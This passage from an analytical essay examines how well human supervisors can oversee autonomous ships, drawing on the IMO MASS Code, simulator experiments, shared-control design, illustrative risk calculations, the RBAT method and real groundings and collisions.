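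The Code is unclear on whether the ship may cross that limit before the master answers. On a strict reading, leaving the limits modifies the plan, so the ship has to wait. On a looser reading, a temporary detour leaves the plan intact, and the ship only has to alert the master. The looser reading makes more sense, because the Code also calls for timely decisions to alter course and for compliance with the collision regulations, and waiting for a sleeping master to answer could cause a collision.

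A company can avoid the problem by having the master approve wider limits for collision avoidance before departure. The master could allow up to two miles of deviation in open water but only 200 metres near a shoal. The ship could then make any avoiding turn within those limits without further approval.

### A hazard seconds away

If a kayak comes out from behind a moored barge 150 metres ahead, a ship at 6 knots would reach it in about 49 seconds. If the ship needs 30 seconds to get clear, the supervisor has 19 seconds to notice the kayak, understand the plan and answer. In the canal experiment described earlier, 20 seconds was reliably enough only for people who supervised one ferry and received a warning. The ship should therefore act at once and let the supervisor override it, rather than wait for approval or for a one-minute veto period to end.

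Immediate action is also risky when the software has misunderstood the scene. Designers can limit this risk by allowing the ship to start only manoeuvres that are easy to undo. Slowing down for a harmless object delays the ship by a minute, but swinging across a busy channel may create a new danger before anyone can intervene.

An unfamiliar hazard may call for more than one arrangement. When the ship's monitor identifies the anchored dive boat as unusual, the ship could slow down immediately, subject to override. It could then propose a wide detour and wait for approval before passing the boat. If wind and traffic allow the ship to keep its distance while it waits, the delay does little harm, and the supervisor makes the decision that depends on knowing what the boat's flag means.

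### Fifty-six decisions in a Norwegian fjord

A simulator experiment from Norway tested a veto arrangement. It appears to be the one described earlier, in which seven deck officer students had little more than the planned route to go by, but the results here concern what they decided. Each participant faced eight encounters, making 56 runs. The encounters were selected from real traffic during 1,010 ferry crossings in Storfjorden, at a point where the fjord is three to four nautical miles wide. The participants supervised an 80-metre container ship with steerable thrusters. The ship alerted them and, unless they intervened, carried out the system's plan one to two minutes later. Sometimes the plan was to keep the same course and speed.

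Three experts had independently assessed the proposed manoeuvres, and in four of the eight encounters the right decision was to intervene. The researchers then calculated two measures:

sensitivity = needed interventions made in time / runs that needed an intervention

specificity = runs correctly left alone / runs that needed no intervention

By coincidence, the number of needless interventions equalled the number of missed or late ones, so sensitivity and specificity were the same. Neither can have been higher than 75%, because participants intervened in at least seven of the 28 runs that needed no intervention. Five of the seven participants did so in one encounter, and the participant who intervened most often did so in at least two others. Always intervening, or never intervening, would have been right in half of the runs.

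Participants varied widely in how often they intervened. One intervened in seven of the eight encounters, including all four that needed it (100% sensitivity), but correctly left the ship alone in only one of the other four (25% specificity). Another intervened only twice and so missed at least half of the needed interventions. If a company assigned these two people to alternate watches on the same ship, the ship would be overseen very differently from one watch to the next.

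The participants did well in simple traffic, where the proposed turn made the system's reasoning obvious. They did worst when a ferry that should have kept its course under the rules gave way to a larger cruise ship. Five participants intervened needlessly in this encounter, and two of them steered the container ship into a close-quarters situation, dangerously near another vessel. Neither noticed, and in interviews afterwards both still believed that they had understood the traffic and acted well.

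This result is the most worrying because these supervisors made a safe situation dangerous and learned nothing from it. A company that relied on supervisors to report their own mistakes would never hear about such cases. To find them, it would have to check the ships' recorded positions.

Participants also rated how well they understood the system's reasoning. Their ratings did not predict how accurate their decisions were and had no clear effect on how often they intervened. With seven participants, a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected. Still, pressing a button marked "I have understood the manoeuvre" would be weak evidence that a supervisor had checked it properly.

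Several participants intervened needlessly: they agreed with the manoeuvre but had to take control to start it sooner. The fastest intervention came after 15 seconds. A "go now" button would let a supervisor approve a good manoeuvre early while keeping the veto period for everyone else. It would also give the other ship earlier notice of the turn.

The experiment differs from real supervision in ways that could push the results in either direction. The participants had never worked with the system, and the chart showed little of the system's reasoning. But they knew that each run would contain a difficult situation, and half of the proposals were faulty, so automation bias had little chance to develop. Madsen and colleagues saw a tendency towards passive decisions when they added explanations and simulations, so more information on the screen may not prevent automation bias in real service.

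### Trust at the moment of decision

Whether a supervisor lets a manoeuvre go ahead also depends on trust, which can change within a single encounter. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, showed 26 seafarers a simulated bulk carrier avoiding a container ship that approached from starboard. They told the seafarers that the bulk carrier was autonomous, but an experienced operator was steering it from a script.

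The ship turned to port at the usual time, or to starboard at the usual time, very early or at the last feasible moment. The port turn broke the collision regulations, but no run ended in a collision. After each run, the seafarers used a seven-point scale to rate their trust at five stages of the run. Trust was fairly steady during routine sailing, fell when the ship decided on a manoeuvre and carried it out, and partly recovered afterwards. Seafarers trusted the ship less when it turned to port than when it turned to starboard at the usual time.

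The fall was statistically significant but small, with average ratings for the five stages ranging only from 3.62 to 3.94. A bigger problem is that the seafarers rated all five stages after seeing how the run ended. Every run looked the same until the ship began to avoid the other vessel, yet the effect of the manoeuvre did not detectably differ between stages. The ending may therefore have affected how the seafarers remembered the beginning.

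If the pattern is real, supervisors receive approval requests just when they trust the ship least. That could be useful, because it is also when they most need to check the ship's plan. Preferring the starboard turn was also sensible, because a port turn in a crossing can surprise the other ship even if it works once.

This preference could become a problem in an unfamiliar situation. The safest manoeuvre may be a turn to port, for example if there are swimmers to starboard, and the rules allow a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A supervisor who judges the manoeuvre by whether it looks conventional might stop it. The contrastive explanations that Jose and colleagues propose could help most here, since a supervisor who reads "starboard turn passes swimmers" can see why the ship is not turning to starboard.

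The seafarers in this study only watched, so their ratings do not show at what level of trust someone would take control, or whether that person would then steer better than the ship.

### Reasons to hesitate

A supervisor may recognise a bad manoeuvre and still hesitate to stop it. An intervention can delay the ship, burn extra fuel and require a report. If the company wants to show that its ships need few people, each intervention also weakens its case. A supervisor whose manager questions every intervention will probably wait for stronger evidence before intervening again.

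The Norwegian and Delft experiments cannot measure this effect, because participants lost nothing by intervening or by expressing distrust. A rough comparison is with the junior officers whom Wróbel and colleagues suspected of calling the master too late. Waiting 30 seconds to be sure is harmless when four and a half minutes are available, but it uses up half the time when only one minute is available.

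Legal responsibility can have the opposite effect, because a supervisor who expects to be blamed for an accident may take control early to show that they acted. This does not reliably offset the pressure to avoid delays. The same person might interrupt harmless manoeuvres when delays do not matter, but hesitate to intervene when the ship is late and their manager is watching.

The Code addresses this indirectly. In its chapter on safety management, IMO asks companies to maintain the master's "overriding authority" and to consider emotional pressure and stress on the people involved. The chapter does not mention penalties for taking control, and it does not explicitly give the same authority to a remote operator who is not the master.

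A company could reduce the pressure on supervisors not to intervene by no longer judging them individually on their number of takeovers, and by treating a precautionary reduction in speed as routine. It could also review a sample of the manoeuvres that supervisors allowed, as well as those they stopped. If only interventions lead to awkward questions, supervisors learn that doing nothing is safer for their careers. The approving authority should not treat fewer interventions as proof that the software is improving, because that gives the company a reason to discourage interventions.

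### What happens when the operator moves the joystick

Taking control sounds like flipping a switch, but it can be gradual. On Christensen and colleagues' research boat, the software and the operator steer together for a short time while control passes from one to the other. The force that the thrusters should produce is

command = (1 − a) × machine + (0.5 + 0.5a) × human

Here "machine" is the force the software commands, "human" is the force the operator commands with the joystick, and a rises from 0 to 1 during the change. At the start, the software's command has full weight and the operator's has half weight. At the end, only the operator's command has any weight.

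Suppose the software asks for a force of 100 in one direction and the operator asks for 100 in the other.

| a | Machine's share | Human's share | Resulting force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | −50 | +50 |
| 1/3 | +67 | −67 | 0 |
| 1/2 | +50 | −75 | −25 |
| 1 | 0 | −100 | −100 |

In the worst case, the operator affects the boat from the first moment, but the boat still pushes the software's way until a reaches one third. If the software commands only 20, the result at a = 0 is 20 − 50 = −30, and the boat pushes the operator's way immediately. In general, this happens when the operator's command is more than twice as strong as the software's, which may usually be true at the boat's cautious speed of one knot.

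This design is meant to make the change smooth. A hard switch would make the force jump instantly from +100 to −100, and an accidental knock of the joystick could take control away from the software.

But mixing two commands can be dangerous even when each is safe alone. If a buoy is straight ahead, the software might steer left of it and the operator right. When a reaches one third, the sideways forces cancel, and the boat heads straight for the buoy. A designer could reduce this risk by removing the software's share as soon as the operator clearly opposes it, and using the gradual change only when both are steering in roughly the same direction.

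### What "immediately" means

Under section 16.5 of the adopted Code, it should be possible to override the navigation system from any location where navigation can be controlled. The means of doing so should be simple, independent of the systems they control, and "allow for control to be taken immediately". Christensen and colleagues worked from a 2024 draft that required the system to be "capable of being overridden at all times", but the adopted section leaves out "at all times".

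The change probably makes little difference on a crewed bridge, because elsewhere in the Code IMO still wants the people responsible to be able to take over at any time. The adopted wording is more realistic for a remote operations centre, because an override from shore needs a working connection.

"Immediately" could refer to several moments. The operator's command may take half a second to reach the ship. The software may then take a few seconds to give up its share of control, and the ship may need a minute or more to turn. If a rises evenly from 0 to 1 over six seconds, two equal and opposite commands cancel after two seconds. A ship at 12 knots travels about 12 metres in that time. That distance hardly matters for a large ship in open water, but it could matter a great deal for a small ferry beside a quay.

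Section 10.7 of the Code, on controllability, is more flexible. Under it, people should be able to take over, adjust or override the system "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption". This could justify a gradual change where a sudden one would be more dangerous. An authority might reasonably accept this if the operator's command has some effect at once and full control follows within a few seconds. The authority would still need a measured time limit for each ship, because neither section gives a number.

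The requirement for independence may be harder to meet. If one computer both chooses the path and mixes the two commands, a single fault could produce a bad manoeuvre and prevent the operator from stopping it. A separate unit that can disconnect the software would be safer.

Under section 18.2.5, it should also be impossible to control a ship from more than one location at the same time. The rule seems intended to prevent two workstations from giving conflicting orders, but an authority could read it more strictly and apply it to a gradual change of control, during which software on the boat and an operator ashore both move it.

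### Who is steering

A supervisor has to know which arrangement applies at any moment. In the diving-flag trials, several operators were unsure. A supervisor who thinks the ship is waiting for approval when it is already turning may take control in a hurry and interrupt a good manoeuvre. It is worse if the supervisor thinks the ship is acting when it is waiting for an answer, because then nobody avoids the hazard.

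This confusion becomes more likely if the same ship uses approval for planned turns and override for sudden hazards. The label "Avoidance manoeuvre: starboard 30°" would fit approval, veto or override. Labels such as "No turn until you approve", "Turning in 1:30 unless you stop it" and "Turning now" would be clearer, and the supervisor could also see from them what will happen if they do nothing.

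Returning control to the software needs similar care. On the research boat, control returns fully to the software if the signal fails during the handover, so that the boat isn't left with nobody in command. But the operator may have taken over because the software had chosen a bad path, and losing the signal would then send the boat back along it. To prevent this, the first movement of the joystick could cancel that path, so that the boat holds position or enters another fallback state if it loses its connection.

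## Calculating whether the supervisor lowers the risk

A supervisor can fail at any stage between the alert and the manoeuvre, and can also do harm by stepping in when the ship was right. The first of two short calculations estimates how often the supervisor averts harm when the ship needs help, and the second weighs that benefit against the harm from needless interventions. Inputs without a named source are illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured them on a ship in service.

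### From the alert to the right action

Suppose a ship is in a situation that will end in harm unless someone steps in. The supervisor averts the harm only if the alert comes, the connection holds, enough time remains and the action is right. With chances of 90%, 95%, 80% and 70%, the result is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.48

The supervisor therefore averts the harm in 48% of these situations, although every link in the chain works at least 70% of the time. Each percentage applies only to cases in which the earlier links have worked. For example, the supervisor takes the right action in 70% of the cases in which they got the alert, had a connection and had enough time.

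Risk analysts draw such a sequence as an event tree. The tree starts with the dangerous situation and splits into success and failure at every link. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that outcome. The table shows how 1,000 situations divide among the branches.

| Link | Chance that it holds | Situations lost here | Harm averted if this link failed half as often |
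|---|---|---|---|
| The alert comes | 90% | 100 | 51% |
| The connection holds | 95% | 45 | 49% |
| Time suffices | 80% | 171 | 54% |
| The action is right | 70% | 205 | 58% |

Better actions bring the largest gain, and a better connection brings the smallest. The best use of a company's money also depends on price, since a second radio link may cost much less than halving people's mistakes. Some measures also raise several of the chances at once. For example, if approaching crowded water more slowly raised the last two chances to 90% and 80%, the supervisor would avert the harm in 62% of situations.

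The 48% also overstates the supervisor's contribution if the ship can sometimes avoid harm without help. If a fallback manoeuvre alone would avert the harm in a third of all situations, spread evenly over the tree, the supervisor adds only 32 percentage points. A wrong action can also be worse than no action, so the 205 situations in the last row may include some in which the ship would have avoided harm on its own.

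### Links that fail together

Multiplying four averages can be misleading, because one cause may weaken several links. Heavy rain hides small boats from the cameras, weakens some satellite links and makes the picture harder to interpret. Suppose one dangerous situation in five occurs in bad weather, with these chances:

| Link | Fair weather | Bad weather | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert comes | 95% | 70% | 90% |
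| The connection holds | 99% | 80% | 95% |
| Time suffices | 87.5% | 50% | 80% |
| The action is right | 77.5% | 40% | 70% |
| **Harm averted** | **64%** | **11%** | **53%** |

The four averages are the same as before, but the total rises from 48% to 53% because several failures now tend to hit the same situation, which can be lost only once. The higher total is not reassuring, because the supervisor is almost useless in bad weather. If an accident in bad weather does ten times as much harm, perhaps because rescuers take longer to arrive, the supervisor averts only about 26% of all the harm.

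Shared causes are a more obvious problem for backups. In March 2019, a blackout left the cruise ship Viking Sky without propulsion or steering in a storm off Norway. The ship, with 1,374 people on board, came within about a ship's length of running aground. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) attributes the blackout to too little lubricating oil in all the diesel generators running at the time, combined with the ship's movement in rough seas. Having several generators protects a ship if one breaks down, but not if all of them are short of oil.

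In paragraph 7.9 of the MASS Code, IMO asks designers to consider foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once. It also says that protection should consist mainly of independent layers, with their number proportional to the risk. By that standard, live video, a supervisor and an override button count as a single layer if they all depend on one satellite link.

### When stepping in does more harm than good

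The chain covers only situations in which the ship needs help. Most of the time it doesn't, and the supervisor can then only leave things as they are or make them worse. Let

- p be the share of the ship's proposed manoeuvres that are bad
- s be the supervisor's sensitivity, the share of bad manoeuvres they stop
- f be the share of good manoeuvres they interrupt, which is one minus the specificity
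- B be the average harm that a justified intervention averts (B no longer stands for the time budget)
- C be the average harm that a needless intervention causes.

Oversight lowers the risk when

p × s × B > (1 − p) × f × C

which is the same as

p > fC / (sB + fC)

With s = 0.7, f = 0.3 and C one tenth of B, p must exceed 0.03/0.73, or about 4%, for the supervisor to lower the risk. A correct decision that comes too late averts nothing, so s should cover the whole chain and not just the person's judgement. If s is 0.48 instead of 0.7 and f stays the same, the break-even value of p rises to about 6%.

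The next table applies the original values to two kinds of situation, again with invented shares of bad manoeuvres.

| Per 1,000 manoeuvres | Routine traffic | Unfamiliar hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Bad manoeuvres | 1 | 300 |
| Harm averted | 0.7 B | 210 B |
| Harm caused | 30 B | 21 B |
| Share of interventions that are justified | 1 in 430 | 1 in 2 |

Near unfamiliar hazards, the supervisor averts ten times as much harm as they cause, but in routine traffic the same supervisor, with the same judgement, causes over 40 times as much harm as they avert. To avoid doing net harm in routine traffic, they would have to interrupt fewer than 0.7% of the good manoeuvres. A supervisor should therefore require strong evidence before interrupting an ordinary crossing, but much less before slowing the ship near an unfamiliar hazard.

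The break-even also depends on the kind of intervention. Slowing down in open water is nearly harmless, so C might be a hundredth of B, which would lower the break-even to 0.4%. If a needless intervention does as much harm as a justified one averts, the break-even is 30%. C isn't always small, since two students in the Storfjorden experiment steered a safe ship dangerously close to another.

Even above the break-even, a supervisor may still do worse than a fixed rule that slows the ship every time. The rule would miss no bad manoeuvres, while this supervisor misses three in ten. If slowing down averted as much harm as a person's intervention, the rule would do better wherever p exceeds about 19%, as it does for the unfamiliar hazards in the table. The supervisor's judgement would then be worth having only when p is between 4% and 19%. In practice, people can often find a better response than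 slowing down, so the useful range is probably wider. Still, this comparison is a good argument for letting the ship start a cautious fallback manoeuvre by itself when a scene looks very strange.

### Why experiments flatter the supervisor

In the Storfjorden experiment, half of the encounters needed an intervention. If sensitivity and specificity were both 75%, the most that the results allow, three in four interventions in the experiment would be justified. At sea, with one bad manoeuvre in 1,000, the same supervisor would still make the right decision 75% of the time, but only about one in 330 interventions would be justified.

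No supervisor would keep interrupting a quarter of all good manoeuvres for long. Supervisors would become more reluctant to step in, which would lower f but probably also s, because they would allow more bad manoeuvres too. So neither rate measured in the laboratory applies to a ship in service.

Researchers have a practical reason to include so many bad manoeuvres. If only one in 1,000 were bad, a participant would have to judge about 1,000 to see one. As a compromise, supervisors could work ordinary shifts in a simulator for several weeks, with a handful of bad manoeuvres at unpredictable times. This would be expensive, but it would measure their performance in conditions much closer to those of the job.

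### Estimating how often people fail

Analysts who cannot measure a person's error rate can estimate it with human reliability analysis, much of which grew out of work on nuclear power plants. They break the job into tasks, such as hearing an alarm, recognising the hazard and choosing a manoeuvre. In one common approach, they give each task a basic error rate and multiply it by factors for the conditions. If the basic error rate for interpreting an alarm is 1%, a factor of ten for very little time and a factor of two for stress raise it to 20%. A further factor of five for a confusing display would raise it to 100%, so the multipliers are clearly rough.

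The estimate is most credible for tasks that people practise and perform by a written procedure. It is less credible for recognising a hazard that nobody foresaw, because people have no procedure for that and haven't practised it. Analysts must also judge how much one mistake raises the chance of the next, since a supervisor who has misread the scene will probably choose the wrong manoeuvre. Simulator studies can replace some of the guesswork. In the canal experiment, everyone given 60 seconds took control in time, but far fewer then kept a safe distance.

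In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) criticise older methods of safety assurance for relying heavily on human operators to reduce risk. They start instead from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, which sets stricter targets where the risk is higher. For a safety function that rarely has to act, the standard's lowest level allows failure on at most about one occasion in ten. The standard doesn't grade people, but the supervisor in the first example would miss even that level, failing on more than half of all occasions.

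### Counting layers with RBAT

The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) mostly does without such percentages. The classification society DNV developed it for EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, to assess whether new uses of automation are at least as safe as conventional shipping. The MASS Code cites it in a footnote alongside four other references on risk assessment, so companies can use it but don't have to. Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2024), in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, set out the procedure, which in simplified form is:

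1. Describe each function, and which person or program performs and supervises it.
2. Work out how the function could go wrong, in which conditions that would be dangerous, and how often the ship meets those conditions.
3. Rank the worst outcome, from one minor injury to several deaths.
4. List the measures that could still prevent the loss. Strike out any that are unsuitable, unreliable, unlikely to survive the original failure, dependent on something that has already failed, or too hard for the operator to use.
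5. Rank the protection by the number of measures left, and combine this with the exposure and the severity to get a level of risk.

Each independent measure raises the protection by one level. A person can take part in several measures, but analysts may count only one for each independent way of detecting the problem. A supervisor with five ways to stop the ship but one way to see the danger therefore counts as one measure.

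For the anchored boat with the diving flag, this rule leaves only one possible protection, a person who compares the camera picture with the other displays. Joystick control, emergency shutdown and anchoring add no protection if nobody notices the danger, and radar cannot detect a flag. Kvinnesland and colleagues allow analysts to count that person once, and only under active supervision, where the person's job is to watch continuously. A supervisor who only responds to alarms may provide no protection here.

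Kvinnesland and colleagues also show why a smaller collision can pose a greater risk. A speed limit may make a collision between two ships survivable, but a kayaker can die even at low speed, and radar may not detect the kayak. The remaining risk can be higher for kayaks than for other ships, even though the ship meets fewer kayaks and hitting one would kill fewer people.

The main weakness of RBAT is that it gives each measure either full credit or none. A supervisor who averts harm 48% of the time gets full credit if the analysts feel confident and none if they don't. In doubtful cases, Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend doing a human reliability analysis first, but that again relies on uncertain percentages. A count of layers can also go out of date. For example, IMO says that if a remote operations centre was approved for one ship, adding a second ship may require a review of the assumptions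 behind the approval.

The result then has to meet the Code's basic criterion, the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", which is not expressed as a number. In the doctoral thesis *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, Twomey (2025) notes that IMO's rules do not clearly define a framework for acceptable levels of safety, which makes it hard to substantiate any claim that autonomy improves safety.

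### When the watch on the bridge fails

Conventional ships are an uneven standard of safety. At 5.06 a.m. on 22 May 2025, the container ship NCL Salten ran ashore near Trondheim in Norway. Schuler (2025), in *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*, reports that the 135-metre ship was travelling at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. The second officer admitted falling asleep while alone on watch. CBS News (2025), citing police, reports that the ship had failed to change course on entering the fjord.

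The ship had a watch alarm, which sounds if the officer shows no activity for some minutes and then alerts others on board. An inspection confirmed that it was off, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reports that the captain had gone off watch at midnight and taken the key with him, so nobody else could switch the alarm on. He told the court that he had been preoccupied with a cargo problem and had forgotten the alarm. The court gave him a 30-day suspended sentence, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. In July 2026 the second officer still denied criminal guilt, NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026) reported.

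The captain's lawyer argued that the ship might have run aground even with the alarm on, because of its speed. This is possible, since such alarms can allow up to 12 minutes between signs of activity, and a ship at 16 knots covers nearly six kilometres in that time. But the alarm was there to wake the officer and to call for help if that failed, so forgetting to switch it on removed both safeguards.

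Software that follows the voyage plan would very probably have made the turn that was missed in this accident, because the turn was routine. But many future supervisors are likely to be in the same position as the person on watch, who was tired and alone at night with little to do.

Adding a second person helps only if that person is there and has a clear role. The Maltese Marine Safety Investigation Unit's *MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters* (2025) describes a chief officer who fell asleep on the bridge after sending a seaman away on a routine safety check. When the container ship Godafoss ran aground in Norway in 2011, one person was on the bridge, although the ship's written procedures required at least two. An analyst relying on those procedures would have counted a second person who wasn't there. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on investigation into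 marine accident M/V Godafoss V2pm7 grounding in Løperen* (2012) found that the company's safety management system had failed to identify this breach of the procedures.

In 2022, the Commodore Goodwill, a ferry company's ship, collided with a fishing boat off Jersey, and three fishers died. Investigators blamed a habit of not integrating lookouts into the watch and shift patterns that left the crew short of sleep, according to *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse* (Davies, 2026).

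The cargo ship Misje Verde had both its master and a pilot (a local expert who guides ships through difficult waters) when it ran down a motorboat near Gothenburg in July 2026. A mother and her daughter died, and a court convicted both men (Eriksson 2026, *Kaptenen och lotsen döms efter olyckan på Tjörn*). *Pilot and master both convicted*, a summary of the judgment, explains that the pilot, who would normally only advise, had taken over the steering and navigation, and that the court held him responsible for the lookout as well. A supervisor ashore and an officer on board could easily divide their work just as unclearly.

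These cases show how a human watch fails, but not how often, because investigators rarely write reports about nights when a tired officer stayed awake and made the turn.

### What the 80% figure leaves out

The 80% figure for human error, mentioned at the start, ignores the accidents that crews prevent. Suppose crews face 10,000 dangerous situations and handle all but 20 safely. Investigators attribute 16 of the 20 accidents, or 80%, to human error and four to other causes.

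Now suppose software replaces the crews and makes none of those 16 errors, while the other four accidents still happen. If the software fails in 0.1% of the situations that the crews handled safely, it adds ten accidents, and the total falls from 20 to 14. If it fails in 0.5% of them, it adds 50, and the total rises to 54. The 80% figure is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell whether replacing the crews makes ships safer.

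Accident statistics record how people contribute to danger much more reliably than how they contribute to recovery. People did both in the Viking Sky incident. After the ship blacked out, its engines restarted before it reached the rocks and the crew regained control, as described in the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*. The investigators also found operational and organisational failings behind the blackout.

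Twomey found limited empirical evidence that autonomy reduces the human contribution to hazards. He accepts that a ship without a crew cannot injure its crew, but considers the broader claim of greater safety unverified. The researcher Stig Ole Johnsen, quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Book Review*, argues that removing people from the bridge does not by itself make these systems safe. Even without a crew, programmers, maintenance staff and supervisors ashore can still make mistakes.

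### Interventions during sea trials

A complete log of interventions from autonomous ships would be much better evidence than accident statistics, but no operator appears to have published one. The five takeovers in Christensen and colleagues' harbour trial resulted from the instructions given to the operators, so they can't be used to estimate how often a ship needs help.

The number of interventions means little without the reasons. Imagine a trial with 40 interventions in 1,000 hours:

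| Reason | Interventions |
|---|---|
| The port required manual control | 15 |
| The supervisor agreed with the manoeuvre but wanted to start sooner | 12 |
| The supervisor was unsure and slowed down | 8 |
| The ship was heading into danger | 5 |

The supervisor took control once every 25 hours, but prevented likely harm only once every 200 hours. To fill in the last row, somebody has to replay the situation in a simulator to see what the ship would have done by itself. The answer is uncertain because other vessels might have reacted differently.

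The log would also need to include the bad manoeuvres that the supervisor allowed. If a review of the ship's recorded movements found two of these, the estimated sensitivity would be five out of seven, or 71%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 96%, so the supervisor might catch fewer than a third of bad manoeuvres or nearly all of them. Pooling logs from many ships during IMO's planned experience-building phase could narrow this range, but only if companies use the same categories and keep the data much longer than the Code's minimum of 30 days.

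### Why counting voyages will not settle it

Severe accidents are too rare for any single fleet to measure how often they happen. To be 95% confident that a ship has fewer than one severe accident per 10,000 voyages, its operator needs about 30,000 voyages without one. Four ships, each making 300 voyages a year, would take 25 years to complete that many.

Comparing ships with and without a supervisor is harder still. Suppose supervision cuts the accident rate from one in 10,000 voyages to one in 20,000. A study with the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level) would need roughly 470,000 voyages of each kind. The same four ships would take nearly 800 years to complete them, and developers would replace the software many times in that period. Authorities are also unlikely to approve the half of the voyages that would have no supervisor.

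Near misses are more common than accidents, so operators can get usable numbers from them sooner. But those numbers indicate accident risk only if near misses and accidents have the same causes. For example, a fleet could halve the number of times its ships pass too close to ferries without getting any better at recognising a diving flag.
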